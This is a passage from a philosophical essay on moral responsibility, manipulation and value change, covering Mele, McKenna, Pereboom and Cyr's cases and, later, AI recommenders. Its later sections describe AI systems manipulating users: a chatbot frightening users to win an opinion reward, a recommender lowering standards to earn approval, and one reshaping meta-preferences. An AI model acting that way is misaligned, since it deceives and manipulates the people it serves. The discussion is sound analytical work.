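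To decide whether Suzie Instant does this freely, McKenna compares her with Suzie Normal. The same god creates Suzie Normal in another world as a fertilized egg, then leaves her alone to grow up. At thirty she happens to match Suzie Instant in every present respect, faces the same choice, and makes it the same way. Compatibilists can hardly deny that Suzie Normal acts freely. McKenna thinks it is arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does too, just because the causes that produced her took a moment instead of thirty years.

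The argument against a history requirement then needs only three steps:

1. Suzie Instant can act freely and be responsible for what she does.
2. Suzie Instant has no past.
3. So a person can act freely and be responsible without having had any particular kind of past.

### Which requirements the argument threatens

If the first step is true, every positive condition is false, because a positive condition requires a certain kind of past. Fischer and Ravizza, for example, require a person to have come to see herself as a fair target of praise and blame, based on appropriate evidence. Suzie does see herself this way, but only because the god made her that way. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, argues that Fischer and Ravizza must either show that people like Suzie are impossible or explain why it matters where her view of herself came from.

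Mele doubts that it matters much how a person came to believe that people can deserve praise or blame. In his example, Phil is a kind man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves either. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief in him without drawing on anything he has experienced. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once he thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would say that he deserves no credit just because surgeons gave him that belief.

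A negative condition, which only rules out certain kinds of past, is easier to defend. Mele now defends one that is narrower than his earlier condition about bypassing. Under it, a person is not responsible for an act if four things are true. First, for years before manipulators got to her, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. Second, she was responsible for having those values. Third, the manipulators changed them suddenly and radically, without her consent and through no fault of hers, which made the act attractive. Fourth, her new values either leave her unable to do anything else, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could do no other, or are the only values that enable her to do anything else.

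Sally, the kind woman who woke up with a killer's values, seems to fit this description. None of it is true of Suzie, who had no earlier values to replace. Mele can therefore excuse Sally without having to excuse Suzie.

A defender of the present-state view may try to extend the argument to Beth. If Suzie's present psychology is enough to make her free, and Beth's is the same in every relevant way, then Beth must be free too. But someone who holds a negative condition can deny that Suzie's present psychology is enough. On this view, she must also lack a certain kind of past, and she meets that condition because she has no past at all.

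McKenna replies that this defence depends on how the condition is worded. It could require a person to have a history free of bypassing, or only that she not have a history that includes bypassing. Suzie, who has no history, passes only the second version, and McKenna thinks nobody would have a reason to accept that version without also having a reason to accept the first. To find out what that reason might be, he imagines two versions of Ann. One worked to develop her values. As a student she sometimes went to family weddings when she should have been writing, and she trained herself to stop. The other, Ann*, absorbed the same values from her parents, both obsessive professors, and never questioned them.

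Suppose brainwashers now replace Ann*'s values. They can't take away a character she made for herself, because she never made one. McKenna suggests that they take away her opportunity to shape her own values, which she had but never used. But Suzie never had that opportunity. If having had it is what matters, the negative condition depends on a positive one, and Suzie is no freer than Beth.

This is a serious difficulty for Mele, but he may be able to answer it by distinguishing losing something from never having had it. A person whose house burns down, for example, is worse off in one way than a person who never owned a house. A negative condition could be about the loss. Its defenders would then have to explain why a loss makes someone less responsible for what she does afterwards, when it might only give her a complaint against whoever caused it.

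McKenna finds the condition about opportunity very appealing but sees a drawback. It isn't clear how many real people get the chance to assess the values they act on, and those who do often have little idea where their choices will lead. If the condition is true, far fewer people may be responsible for what they do than we usually think.

### Is Suzie really responsible?

Historical theorists can also reject the argument's first step by denying that Suzie can act at all, as some philosophers would. On a view like Donald Davidson's, thoughts depend on the right sort of causal history, so a being who came into existence fully formed would have no thoughts at first. Mele takes this possibility seriously. In 1995 he described Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and can drop any of them at will. He argued that she could hold her values autonomously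 if such a being is possible, but he has never claimed that such a being is possible. McKenna considers Athena a poor test because ordinary people can't drop their values at will, so he gave Suzie unsheddable values.

Mele gets around Davidson's objection with a thought experiment. Technicians grow cloned human bodies, keeping them unconscious for years while exercising their muscles. They then give one body a copy of a real person's whole psychology, including false memories that match the person's real ones. This "minuteling" wakes up and can live for at most a minute. Because its mental states come from a real person's mind, even Davidson could allow that it has thoughts. Mele imagines it facing an important moral decision at once, and says he doesn't know whether it would be responsible for what it decides.

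The minuteling may also be the original person in a second place rather than a new person, in which case it has a past after all. Mele suspects that if such cases fail because the being can't think or isn't new, we learn something from them about agency or personal identity but not much about responsibility.

Suzie's false beliefs raise another doubt, because ignorance often excuses people. She presumably has no sister, for example, so there is no wedding for her to miss. McKenna borrows a reply from Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers and picks an action that doesn't depend on any of the false beliefs. He also asks readers to imagine vividly that Suzie has insulted their child or cheated them out of money. Most people would probably resent her, even if they knew how she came to exist.

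This suggests that we would treat Suzie as a person who can answer for what she does, but it doesn't tell us how much blame she deserves. According to Mele, this is hard to judge because stories about instant people combine a first responsible act, which normally happens in early childhood, with something only an adult does, such as a gruesome murder. A child's first responsible act is more likely to be helping a playmate find his shoes. Mele suggests that someone who is not responsible for any part of the inner condition she acts from may lack "full-blown" responsibility for the act. *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, by Cyr, similarly holds that Suzie and Beth are equally responsible for staying late at work, but that both are less responsible than Ann. If this is right, the first step is true in a weak form, which is still enough to refute a positive condition under which Suzie cannot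 be responsible at all.

Another option is to limit the requirement to people who have a past. Haji holds that nobody needs a past to be responsible, but anyone who has one needs the right kind. Familiar rules work in the same way. A new driver can get a licence without any driving record, while an experienced driver can lose his because of a bad one. The limit therefore need not be just a device for avoiding the Suzie case. Mele counts Haji's position as a historical view, since it implies that two people with the same psychology can differ in responsibility because of their pasts.

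### A child's first responsible act

Suzie is imaginary, but everyone starts out somewhat like her, because a child's first responsible act comes from a character the child is not responsible for having.

A historical theorist can't require that, to be responsible for an act, a person must be responsible for the values behind it. She would have to be responsible for those values because of earlier acts, for those acts because of still earlier values, and so on without end. In *Historical Moral Responsibility*, Barnes (2017) finds Haji and Cuypers's attempt to solve this problem unsatisfactory.

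Cyr uses the comparison between Beth and such a child to argue against both positive and negative conditions. The example of the "little agents" Tony and Anton serves the same purpose. Both are kind to a sister, but manipulators have only just given Anton the values that Tony grew up with.

One could object that Beth, unlike a child, had a say in her old character and has now lost it. Cyr replies that ordinary people lose characters they had a say in too. Nomy Arpaly describes committed party animals who become committed workers and put the change down to age, and people who begin to value parenthood the moment an unwanted child is born. We don't usually say that these people have stopped being responsible. Cyr adds that Beth will surely be responsible again at some point, and that it would be odd to demand more of her before then than we demand of a child. Historical theorists could say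 that she needs time to live with her new values and test them, but they would then have to explain how long this takes. That is easier to explain on Cyr's own view, on which her responsibility starts low and can grow.

McKenna has suggested a compromise in which Mele's historical condition applies to developed adults and a non-historical one applies to beginners. For a child who is just becoming responsible, only the content of her first values would matter, since some values are so objectionable that they prevent a child from being a moral agent. Their source would be irrelevant, because a child's first values are "dumb luck" in any case.

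Mele tests this idea on two boys. Mickey is a nice child who does something kind for a playmate, and this is arguably the first act for which he is responsible. Mike was a little rascal who would certainly have been unkind in the same situation, but overnight manipulators replaced his values with ones that match Mickey's, and now he is kind too. Mele thinks Mickey deserves a little credit and Mike doesn't. Mele's own four-part condition can't explain why, because Mike was never responsible for his old values. Mele instead explains the difference by pointing out that manipulators implanted the new values without Mike's consent, that these values are very different from his old ones, and that he had no chance of being kind without them.

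The case is more persuasive in reverse. Suppose the manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values overnight and he gleefully does something nasty the next morning. Blaming him seems unfair, but his new values are only those of an ordinary naughty child, so McKenna's rule about objectionable content would not excuse him. It is less obvious that Mike deserves no credit, perhaps because withholding credit from a child who has been kind seems mean. But if how a child got his values can excuse him from blame, history matters even for beginners.

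Cyr does not say what Anton was like before the manipulation, and these boys show why that matters. If Anton already had values much like Tony's, the manipulators changed very little, and it is easy to agree that he and Tony are equally responsible. If he was more like Mike, they replaced his outlook with one like Tony's, and Mele's reasons apply. So a historical theorist can accept Cyr's verdict about the first version of Anton and reject it about the second.

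Cyr introduces a third boy, little Anthony, to show that history affects how responsible people are. Anthony is exactly like Tony, except that at some earlier time he endorsed the value he places on being a good brother. Cyr thinks this small difference in their pasts makes Anthony more responsible than Tony for the same kindness. This is a problem for McKenna's suggestion that Ann is responsible for more things than Beth but equally responsible for any one act.

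### Ernie and Professor Plum

Unlike Suzie, Mele's Ernie has all the history that positive conditions require, yet many people still feel that he is not responsible. In Mele's story, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic world, in which the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows both in full detail. She works out which fertilized egg, placed in a woman named Mary, would grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that egg atom by atom and does nothing more. Ernie grows up normally, and thirty years later he thinks things over and does what Diana wanted.

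The *zygote argument*, which takes its name from the fertilized egg, uses Ernie against compatibilism:

1. Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
2. He does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do.

No history requirement discussed so far helps a compatibilist here, because Ernie had a childhood and learned from it, and nobody ever bypassed his judgment. The argument also threatens the case for Suzie Instant, because Suzie Normal is very much like Ernie. Anyone who excuses Ernie should probably excuse Suzie Normal too, and then comparing the two Suzies no longer gives us a reason to think Suzie Instant is free.

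Derk Pereboom's four cases of Professor Plum, who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, lead to the same conclusion. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum considers what to do. In the second, he was programmed early in life. In the third, he was strictly trained at home and in his community. In the fourth, he lives an ordinary life in a deterministic world. Buckareff explains in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) that Plum satisfies four leading compatibilist accounts in every case: he acts in character, has the will he wants, responds to reasons and can control himself in light of moral reasons.

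Pereboom argues that the best explanation of why Plum is never responsible is that factors beyond his control determine his decision every time. Plum would seem just as blameless if a spontaneously formed machine did the neuroscientists' work, so the explanation doesn't depend on other people being involved.

The third case connects these stories with ordinary life, because families and communities train every child. McKenna quotes Robert Kane making a similar point about B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. The people in Skinner's community can do whatever they want, but their planners have conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. The fictional founder calls it "the freest place on earth". Kane thinks its citizens lack free will in a deeper sense, because other people created their purposes. Mele's four-part condition does not apply to them, since they never had long-standing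 values to overturn. His older condition may not apply either, because a small child has few capacities to bypass. If something is wrong with Walden Two, neither condition seems to explain what it is.

### Accepting the result or finding a difference

Some philosophers deny that Ernie is excused. John Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, considers a couple, John and Mary, who conceive a child for a specific purpose. Fischer argues that their intentions don't affect whether Ernie is responsible for what he does thirty years later. Many parents have had plans for their children, and we don't usually excuse the children when the plans succeed. Frankfurt would agree, since he thinks circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway. Cova (2022), in *‘It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start’*, concludes that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support the zygote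 argument.

An opponent can meet this reply by weakening the first step. As De Marco and Cyr explain, Patrick Todd argues that the opponent needs to claim only that Ernie is *less* blameworthy than he would otherwise be. Todd thinks compatibilism is false if determinism alone makes everyone less blameworthy. The weaker claim might persuade someone who won't excuse Ernie completely. But some compatibilists answer that determinism could reduce everyone's responsibility without removing it.

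Other philosophers accept that Ernie is excused and look for a difference between him and everyone else. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, rejects the second step after reflecting on Diana's role, and Buckareff mentions several similar replies. On these views, Diana's intention governs what happens and Ernie carries out her plan, whereas ordinary causes have no plan. *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* (2021) attributes Ernie's excuse to the special initial conditions that make manipulating him possible, and argues that these conditions are unrelated to whether determinism is true.

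Mickelson's explanation is instead that Ernie did not create himself in the way free will would require. Nobody else did either, so this would mean that free will is impossible even if determinism is false.

In *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), Stephen Kearns uses a dilemma to argue that Ernie's case is no threat to compatibilism. If the manipulation is what excuses a person, then people nobody has manipulated are relevantly different. If it isn't, the argument should work just as well with a story without a manipulator, and Kearns thinks such stories don't produce the same reaction.

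Buckareff looks for the difference in Plum's first case, and argues that Plum doesn't even decide to kill White there. The argument begins with Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. The climber's desire caused the man to fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally, because the desire caused the fall in the wrong way. Christopher Peacocke described a related case, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and produces the matching movements in his body. The man moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist decides whether he moves at all.

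Buckareff thinks the same thing happens to Plum. Plum sets out to make up his mind, and the neuroscientists steer the process to the result they want. On his account, an exercise of agency has to begin with the person's own intention and stay under the person's guidance throughout, and Plum loses that guidance. He keeps it in the fourth case. Buckareff contrasts the neuroscientists with an implant that replaces damaged brain tissue and lets Plum make decisions again. The implant has no goal of its own and works as a part of Plum, whereas the neuroscientists ensure a particular decision.

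This explains well what is wrong when someone interferes with a decision while a person is making it. It is less convincing about a single push just before Plum starts to reason, because he might then do the reasoning himself. Buckareff answers that the neuroscientists guarantee the outcome. But Diana also guarantees what Ernie will do, and it is hard to believe that Ernie has never decided anything in thirty years. The explanation doesn't cover Sally either. Her psychologists finish their work while she is asleep, and the next day she forms her intention and carries it out without further help from them.

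Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, points out that anyone who excuses the victim in some of these cases but not in others needs a plausible condition that the excused victims fail to meet. A historical condition can excuse Plum in the first case if the button changes him enough, but not in the second, because there Plum was never any different. So a compatibilist who holds a historical view has good reason to say, as Fischer does about Ernie, that people designed from the start can be responsible.

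### When there is an earlier self

De Marco and Cyr call what happened to Sally *mid-life manipulation* and what Diana did *original design*. There is some evidence that people react to the two for different reasons. Sally's story can be retold in a world without determinism. In that version, Paru, who was as sweet as Sally until manipulators changed her, dislikes her twin neighbours. Until the moment she chooses, it is undetermined whether she will kill one twin, kill the other or fall unconscious. She kills one of them, and she still seems not to be responsible. De Marco and Cyr know of only one attempt to do the same with a person designed from the start, and it is hard to write a version in which that person meets the usual conditions for free will and still seems blameless. So determinism may be most of what worries people about Ernie, whereas the worry about Sally is about what happened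 to her.

Someone judging a change in an existing person can therefore leave much of this dispute aside. If ordinary upbringing is no better than design, that applies equally to Elsa's boredom with jazz before she joined the cult and to her love of it afterwards, so it can't explain why one should be more her own than the other. Suzie's case shows at most that a person can be autonomous without a past. Elsa has a past, so Suzie's case gives us no reason to ignore what the cult did. It does give us a reason not to treat values as foreign merely because nobody can say where they came from.

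We can compare the later Elsa with the earlier one. We can ask what the earlier Elsa cared about, whether she agreed to the change, and whether she had a chance to assess it while she still had her old values. The cases of Mickey and Mike suggest that these questions matter even when the earlier person was not responsible for her values, and even when those values were worse than the new ones. The case of Ann* suggests that they matter even when the earlier person had never examined her values. None of these questions makes sense for Suzie at the moment of her creation.

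The comparison depends on choosing the right earlier time. Mele's condition describes a sudden and radical change, and a cult that worked on someone for ten years might never cause one. Each month she would differ only slightly from the month before, and her old values might be clear only to someone who looked back to the beginning. For people raised in a cult from infancy, as for the citizens of Walden Two, there may be no suitable earlier time to compare with.

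The judgment of the person can also change while the facts about the influence stay the same. Cyr argues that people gradually make their characters less a matter of luck by reflecting on their values, reshaping them and endorsing them. Beth could do this with the values her dean chose for her, and after some years of honest reflection they might be as much her own as Ann's are, even though the dean had her brainwashed.

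## Whether the person is autonomous and whether the influence was wrong

Even if Beth regains her autonomy by making her new values her own after years of reflection, the dean who hired the brainwashers still wronged her. So whether a person governs herself is a separate question from whether someone influenced her wrongly. Philosophers devised the stories about brainwashing and instant people mainly to learn about the victim's autonomy or responsibility, whereas a measure of manipulation is supposed to detect what the influencer did.

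The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes the wholesale reprogramming in those stories, which it calls global manipulation, from ordinary manipulation such as guilt trips and nagging. Few philosophers have explored how the two are connected. Because ordinary manipulation leaves most of a person's mind alone, it is easier to see how it can be wrong without much affecting the person's autonomy.

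### Where the answers come apart

In the encyclopedia's main example, Irving wants Tonya to do something she would rather not do. Reasoning with her has failed, so he considers other tactics, such as making her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. Suppose he keeps telling her that she misremembers things, but she checks her diary, finds that she was right, and ignores him. Her beliefs and values are unchanged, yet Irving has behaved badly. Some people would say he only tried to manipulate her. Even so, a measure that counted only successful attempts would miss his conduct just because Tonya had a diary to check.

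In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Few people think the deception makes Othello innocent, since infidelity would not have justified the killing. He weighed what he believed and acted on his own jealousy. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation typically relies on the victim to make a choice in this way, and therefore doesn't take away the victim's autonomy. Her opponents can reply that false beliefs prevent people from achieving the ends they have chosen, which is arguably a loss of autonomy too. Iago acted wrongly whether or not Othello was autonomous.

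A person can also become less autonomous without being manipulated. Suppose a stroke leaves a cautious man so impulsive that he gambles away his savings while wishing he could stop. On almost any view he governs himself less well than before, and a good end-state test would detect this, but nobody has manipulated him. Inferring manipulation is even riskier when the only evidence is an unusual choice. The encyclopedia cites Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists were too quick to see manipulation behind purchases they considered irrational. Skwire thought this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than the economists.

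Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving keeps her away with an invented story. A year later she is freer than she would have been without the lie. Irving's action may well have been right on balance, but an honest way of helping her would have been better, so the lie still counts against him. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it reduces autonomy can say that Irving reduced Tonya's autonomy when he lied and increased it over the year. This is plausible, but an end-state test applied after a year would detect only the increase.

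Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, criticize researchers who assume that manipulative technology must reduce people's autonomy. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app to free herself from convention. The app reminds her of her goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped them, and prompts her to reconsider them, partly in light of what its algorithm rates as good reasons. She eventually drops several old friends and devotes herself to training for a triathlon. Cordula endorses all this and responds well to reasons, but Klenk and Hancock sense that she has given the app too much of her life and that it has manipulated her.

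The example is not very convincing, because Cordula wanted an app that would do this, and she could depend on it too much without being manipulated by it. Othello's case makes the point better. But Klenk and Hancock are right that a manipulated person may or may not lose autonomy. The loss is not part of the definition of manipulation in the way that being unmarried is part of the definition of a bachelor. Researchers who claim that a manipulative system has reduced people's autonomy therefore need evidence that it did.

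The debate about autonomy is therefore of limited use in designing a measure of manipulation. If the present-state view is correct, two people with the same psychology are equally autonomous, but the people who influenced them may not have behaved equally well. So Frankfurt could be right about autonomy and an end-state test could still be a bad test for manipulation. If Mele is right instead, that wouldn't establish a historical test either, because the storm that changed Natalie gave her a bad history without any manipulator. The case for a historical test is simpler and doesn't depend on whether Beth is autonomous. Manipulation is something that one party does to another, and a person can reach the same end state whether or not anyone did it.

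The autonomy debate still matters for judging how much damage an influence has done and deciding what should happen next. If Beth's new values are not her own, there may be a case for restoring the old ones even though she doesn't want them back. If they are her own, restoring the old ones against her will would repeat what the dean did. Evidence that a person can no longer reconsider her views is also useful, because losing that ability is a harm in itself and a good reason to look for a cause.

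### What makes an influence manipulative

A historical test needs an account of which methods are manipulative. One popular idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that work without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, so it would exclude all of Irving's tactics. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended a looser version, on which manipulation is influence that is hidden, in that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. But most people would call a teenager who nags for a new phone manipulative, even though the parent knows what the teenager wants and how the nagging is supposed to work.

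Another idea is that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, for example, and guilt falls short if the person has done nothing wrong. This describes Iago well. But in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Carola may understand her situation perfectly, and her fear for him may be appropriate.

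Mark's threat fits a third account, on which manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is a good idea but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. But this account doesn't cover every case, because Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

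Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most of the examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle has since suggested that both cause mistakes, because people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgment. This doesn't seem true of Carola, who may be right to eat the lunch. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition will work, and that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest cases.

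A measure can probably do without a definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. Researchers can count false statements, threats and appeals to undeserved guilt separately, and readers who define manipulation differently can still use the counts.

### Influence without intentions

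Some of these features don't depend on what is in the influencer's mind. Whether an influence is hidden depends on what the target can notice, and pressure depends on the bad consequences the target faces, so a computer program could use either. Noggle's version of trickery is harder to apply, because it compares the target's state of mind with what the manipulator thinks it should be, and a recommender system may have no beliefs about that. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which a program that leads someone to a false belief could count as tricking them even if it has no beliefs of its own.

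Intentions are not always clear in human cases either. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron thinks that wanting a certain result and being reckless about how to get it is enough to make someone a manipulator.

Klenk goes further and defines manipulation as influencing someone without choosing the method for its potential to reveal reasons to them. On this account, a cafeteria manager who puts salad where people will take more of it is manipulating them, however good the salad is for them. A politician who cares nothing for the environment but gives voters sound arguments for protecting it because those arguments win elections is also manipulating them. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) defines manipulation without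 referring to a mind, as influence that is aimed at a goal and whose means aren't explained by the purpose of revealing reasons. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* uses YouTube's recommender as an example of influence that is neither intended nor accidental, because the system's function is to maximize engagement.

A chatbot rewarded whenever a user adopts a given opinion will learn whichever method works, whether that is frightening the user or presenting evidence. Klenk's account therefore seems to count the chatbot as manipulative even when all its arguments are sound. That is a reasonable warning about the chatbot, since a system that uses evidence only because it works may switch to another method that works better. But the account is a poor way to judge a single conversation, because a user who has heard and understood a good argument has little to complain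 about. It would also count dressing up for a job interview as manipulative, and few people would agree.

Deciding that a machine can manipulate doesn't settle who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that an algorithm might be called manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. The designer could then be at fault even if neither the designer nor the algorithm intended to manipulate anyone. Some definitions written for AI systems replace intention with incentive, which also avoids having to determine what a machine intends.

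### Changes that people direct themselves

Ammann judges the whole process by which a person's values change, rather than classifying methods one by one. Ammann calls some of these changes *legitimate*, a word borrowed from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. The standard concerns procedure because a change in someone's values also changes how they evaluate things. Daniel's evenings at jazz concerts are a waste of time by his old tastes and well spent by his new ones, and it isn't clear which tastes to use when judging whether the change was good.

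Ammann proposes that a change is legitimate to the degree that the person determines it, which includes being able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel suspected that he was missing something. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this a *proleptic reason*, an inkling of a value that he couldn't yet fully appreciate. He directed his own change, whereas the cult took control of Elsa's, and Finley's falls somewhere in between. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and doesn't expect it to settle every case.

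A reader of Ammann's essays objected that people take on the values of every group they join. They often pretend to hold these values at first, and after pretending for long enough they really do hold them. The reader thinks this is mostly fine, although hardly anyone directs it. A new employee who comes to care about punctuality after a year among punctual colleagues didn't set out to change. But he could have noticed what was happening, argued with his colleagues or found another job. So being able to correct a change may matter more than having started it deliberately.

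The core claim of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. In support of the second part of this claim, Ammann argues that a society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian, even if its citizens were content. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, Ammann adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

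An AI system could interfere with this ability without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which expressing a value as an explicit measure narrows people's attention. A student who concentrates on her grade average may notice her own curiosity less, and so have fewer chances to discover that it matters to her. In another of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby or community. If the assistant only looks for things that suit his existing values or make him more predictable, he may never come across something he would have learned to love.

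The assistant's influence on George would be hard for any measure to detect. His answers to a questionnaire stay the same all year, so his distance from his starting state is zero, and the assistant's messages contain no lies or threats. The loss shows up only when George is compared with people whose assistants sometimes suggested something unfamiliar. Even then, the assistant may not have wronged him, since a bookshop that stocks what its customers already like has a similar effect. The case against the assistant would be much stronger if George had begun to explore something new and the assistant had steered him back.

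### Changes that nobody can stop halfway

Another reader asked about a change that a person approves of now, and would still approve of with more knowledge, but can't correct once it is under way. The reader compared it to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle is dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that there is a single answer to what someone would approve of with more knowledge, or that anyone could apply such a test without knowing the answer.

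Those doubts are reasonable, but they don't apply to the person's present approval, which may be enough. Patients under anaesthetic can't stop an operation, but surgeons don't wrong them by continuing, because the patients agreed beforehand to a period without control. The bridge example suggests that informed agreement can substitute for the ability to correct a change. The harder the change is to undo, the more the person needs to understand before agreeing to it.

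Agreement raises another problem when it binds a later self. In one reader's thought experiment, a pacifist can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him one percent more like a mass murderer. After taking one pill he is a little more willing to take the next, and he could end up as a killer. He might protect himself by first signing a legal agreement that limits what his later self may do. But if his later self objects to the agreement, it is unclear which of them should count as the person who determines the change.

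The pills are a problem for Ammann's criterion even without the agreement. The pacifist takes each pill voluntarily and can refuse the next one, so he seems to direct the process throughout. But each pill makes him less like the person who started, so being able to stop protects him less each time. A recommender could have a similar effect if each video a person chose to watch made a slightly more extreme one appealing. Someone who looked only at the individual choices would find nothing wrong. This is a reason to ask what the person wanted at the start as well as at each step.

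The agreement is easier to defend if it limits only what the later self does. A contract that keeps the pacifist away from weapons leaves him free to think he was foolish to sign it. If he arranged for someone to reverse every change in his values, he would prevent himself from learning anything that might show his present values to be wrong. By Ammann's standard, that arrangement would block legitimate changes as well as dangerous ones.

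### Asking whether the person approves

These cases suggest testing whether the person approves, but the result depends on when and how one asks. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest asking beforehand. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could check that the user was comfortable with the change before showing the item. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about content so they can avoid films likely to upset them.

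Approval given before the change has the advantage that the influence hasn't yet affected it. But people may not know enough to give it. Someone who agrees to take an antidepressant has not agreed to a rare reaction that changes his personality. Before he started listening, Daniel could not have appreciated the love of jazz he was being asked to approve. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* discusses a similar difficulty in deciding whether to adopt a child. A person who prefers to remain child-free may come to prefer being a parent after adopting. Pettigrew treats the person as a collective of earlier and later selves with different values, so the earlier self doesn't automatically get a veto.

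Asking people afterwards whether they approve raises the same problem as Elsa, who is glad to love jazz. This problem gets worse when a system is trained to obtain approval. Suppose one way of recommending music leaves people's standards unchanged, and 60% of them are pleased with the result. Another way makes people less demanding, and 90% of them are pleased, although only 20% would have been by their original standards. A system rewarded for approval after the fact will learn to use the second method, because lowering people's standards earns it more approval.

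A third option is to ask what the person would approve of if they had full information and plenty of time. This handles simple deception, because Othello would drop his suspicion if he knew everything. It works less well for Elsa, who would still judge the facts by her new values, as Beth would under Christman's test.

It is also unclear which conditions are ideal. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that favouring calm, informed reflection is itself a preference about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A cult that teaches its members to distrust calm reflection therefore changes both what they want and what full information and time to think would mean for them. Researchers can avoid this problem by imposing their own idea of ideal conditions, but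 then they no longer rely only on the person's approval.

### Preferences about how preferences change

Frankfurt's second-order desires are an example of *meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a guilty pleasure, such as enjoying a film while wishing one didn't. People can also have preferences about what they will like in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. That author would welcome a recommender gradually changing this, but somebody trying to give up a food would not welcome being made fonder of it. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Two users might see the same videos and change in the same way for the same reasons, even though only one of them wanted to change.

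They also discuss *preference-change preferences*, which concern the method of change. Someone may be happy for her tastes to develop through experience and argument, but not through subliminal messages. These preferences partly solve the problem with asking people beforehand. Daniel couldn't judge in advance what loving jazz would be like, but he could easily have said that he was willing to find out by going to concerts but not by taking drugs. Elsa could have made a similar statement before she met the cult, and it would have counted against everything the cult did.

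Franklin and colleagues note, however, that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A system that relied on meta-preferences would also have to discover them. Ashton and Franklin suggest showing users what the system has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and letting them say whether it matches their preferences more broadly.

A system could start by changing a person's meta-preferences. For example, a recommender could first persuade someone that anger is a sign of moral seriousness, and she would then welcome videos that make her angrier. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that this would get around their proposal, and they leave open how easy it would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their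 wish to be healthy. But they also say that an experience such as a chronic illness can change meta-preferences, so this stability reduces the problem without removing it.

Adding another level doesn't help, since a system could influence preferences about meta-preferences too. Klenk and Hancock point out that, more generally, whenever a person endorses something, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then whether the grounds for her endorsement were really hers, and so on without end. Manipulation could have occurred at any step. They conclude that a theory of autonomy has to allow for some manipulation, because otherwise hardly any action would be autonomous.

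The regress is less of a problem for a measure of manipulation, because the measure only has to trace what one influencer did. To judge a recommender, it is enough to know that a user disliked flattery before the recommender began to influence her and that it flattered her anyway. We don't need to know whether her dislike came from her parents or from a magazine. Luck or earlier manipulation may have largely shaped her preferences by then, but the recommender is not responsible for that.

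A rule that used her preferences about methods could therefore start from those she had at first contact. Let M₀ be the set of methods she accepted then, and Mₜ the set she accepts after step t. The rule permits a change at step t + 1, including a change to the set itself, if the method that caused it belongs to Mₜ. If the recommender used flattery to make her accept flattery, the rule would not permit that change or any later changes that depended on it. Any change can be checked by working back to M₀ in a finite number of steps, so there is no endless series of higher preferences.

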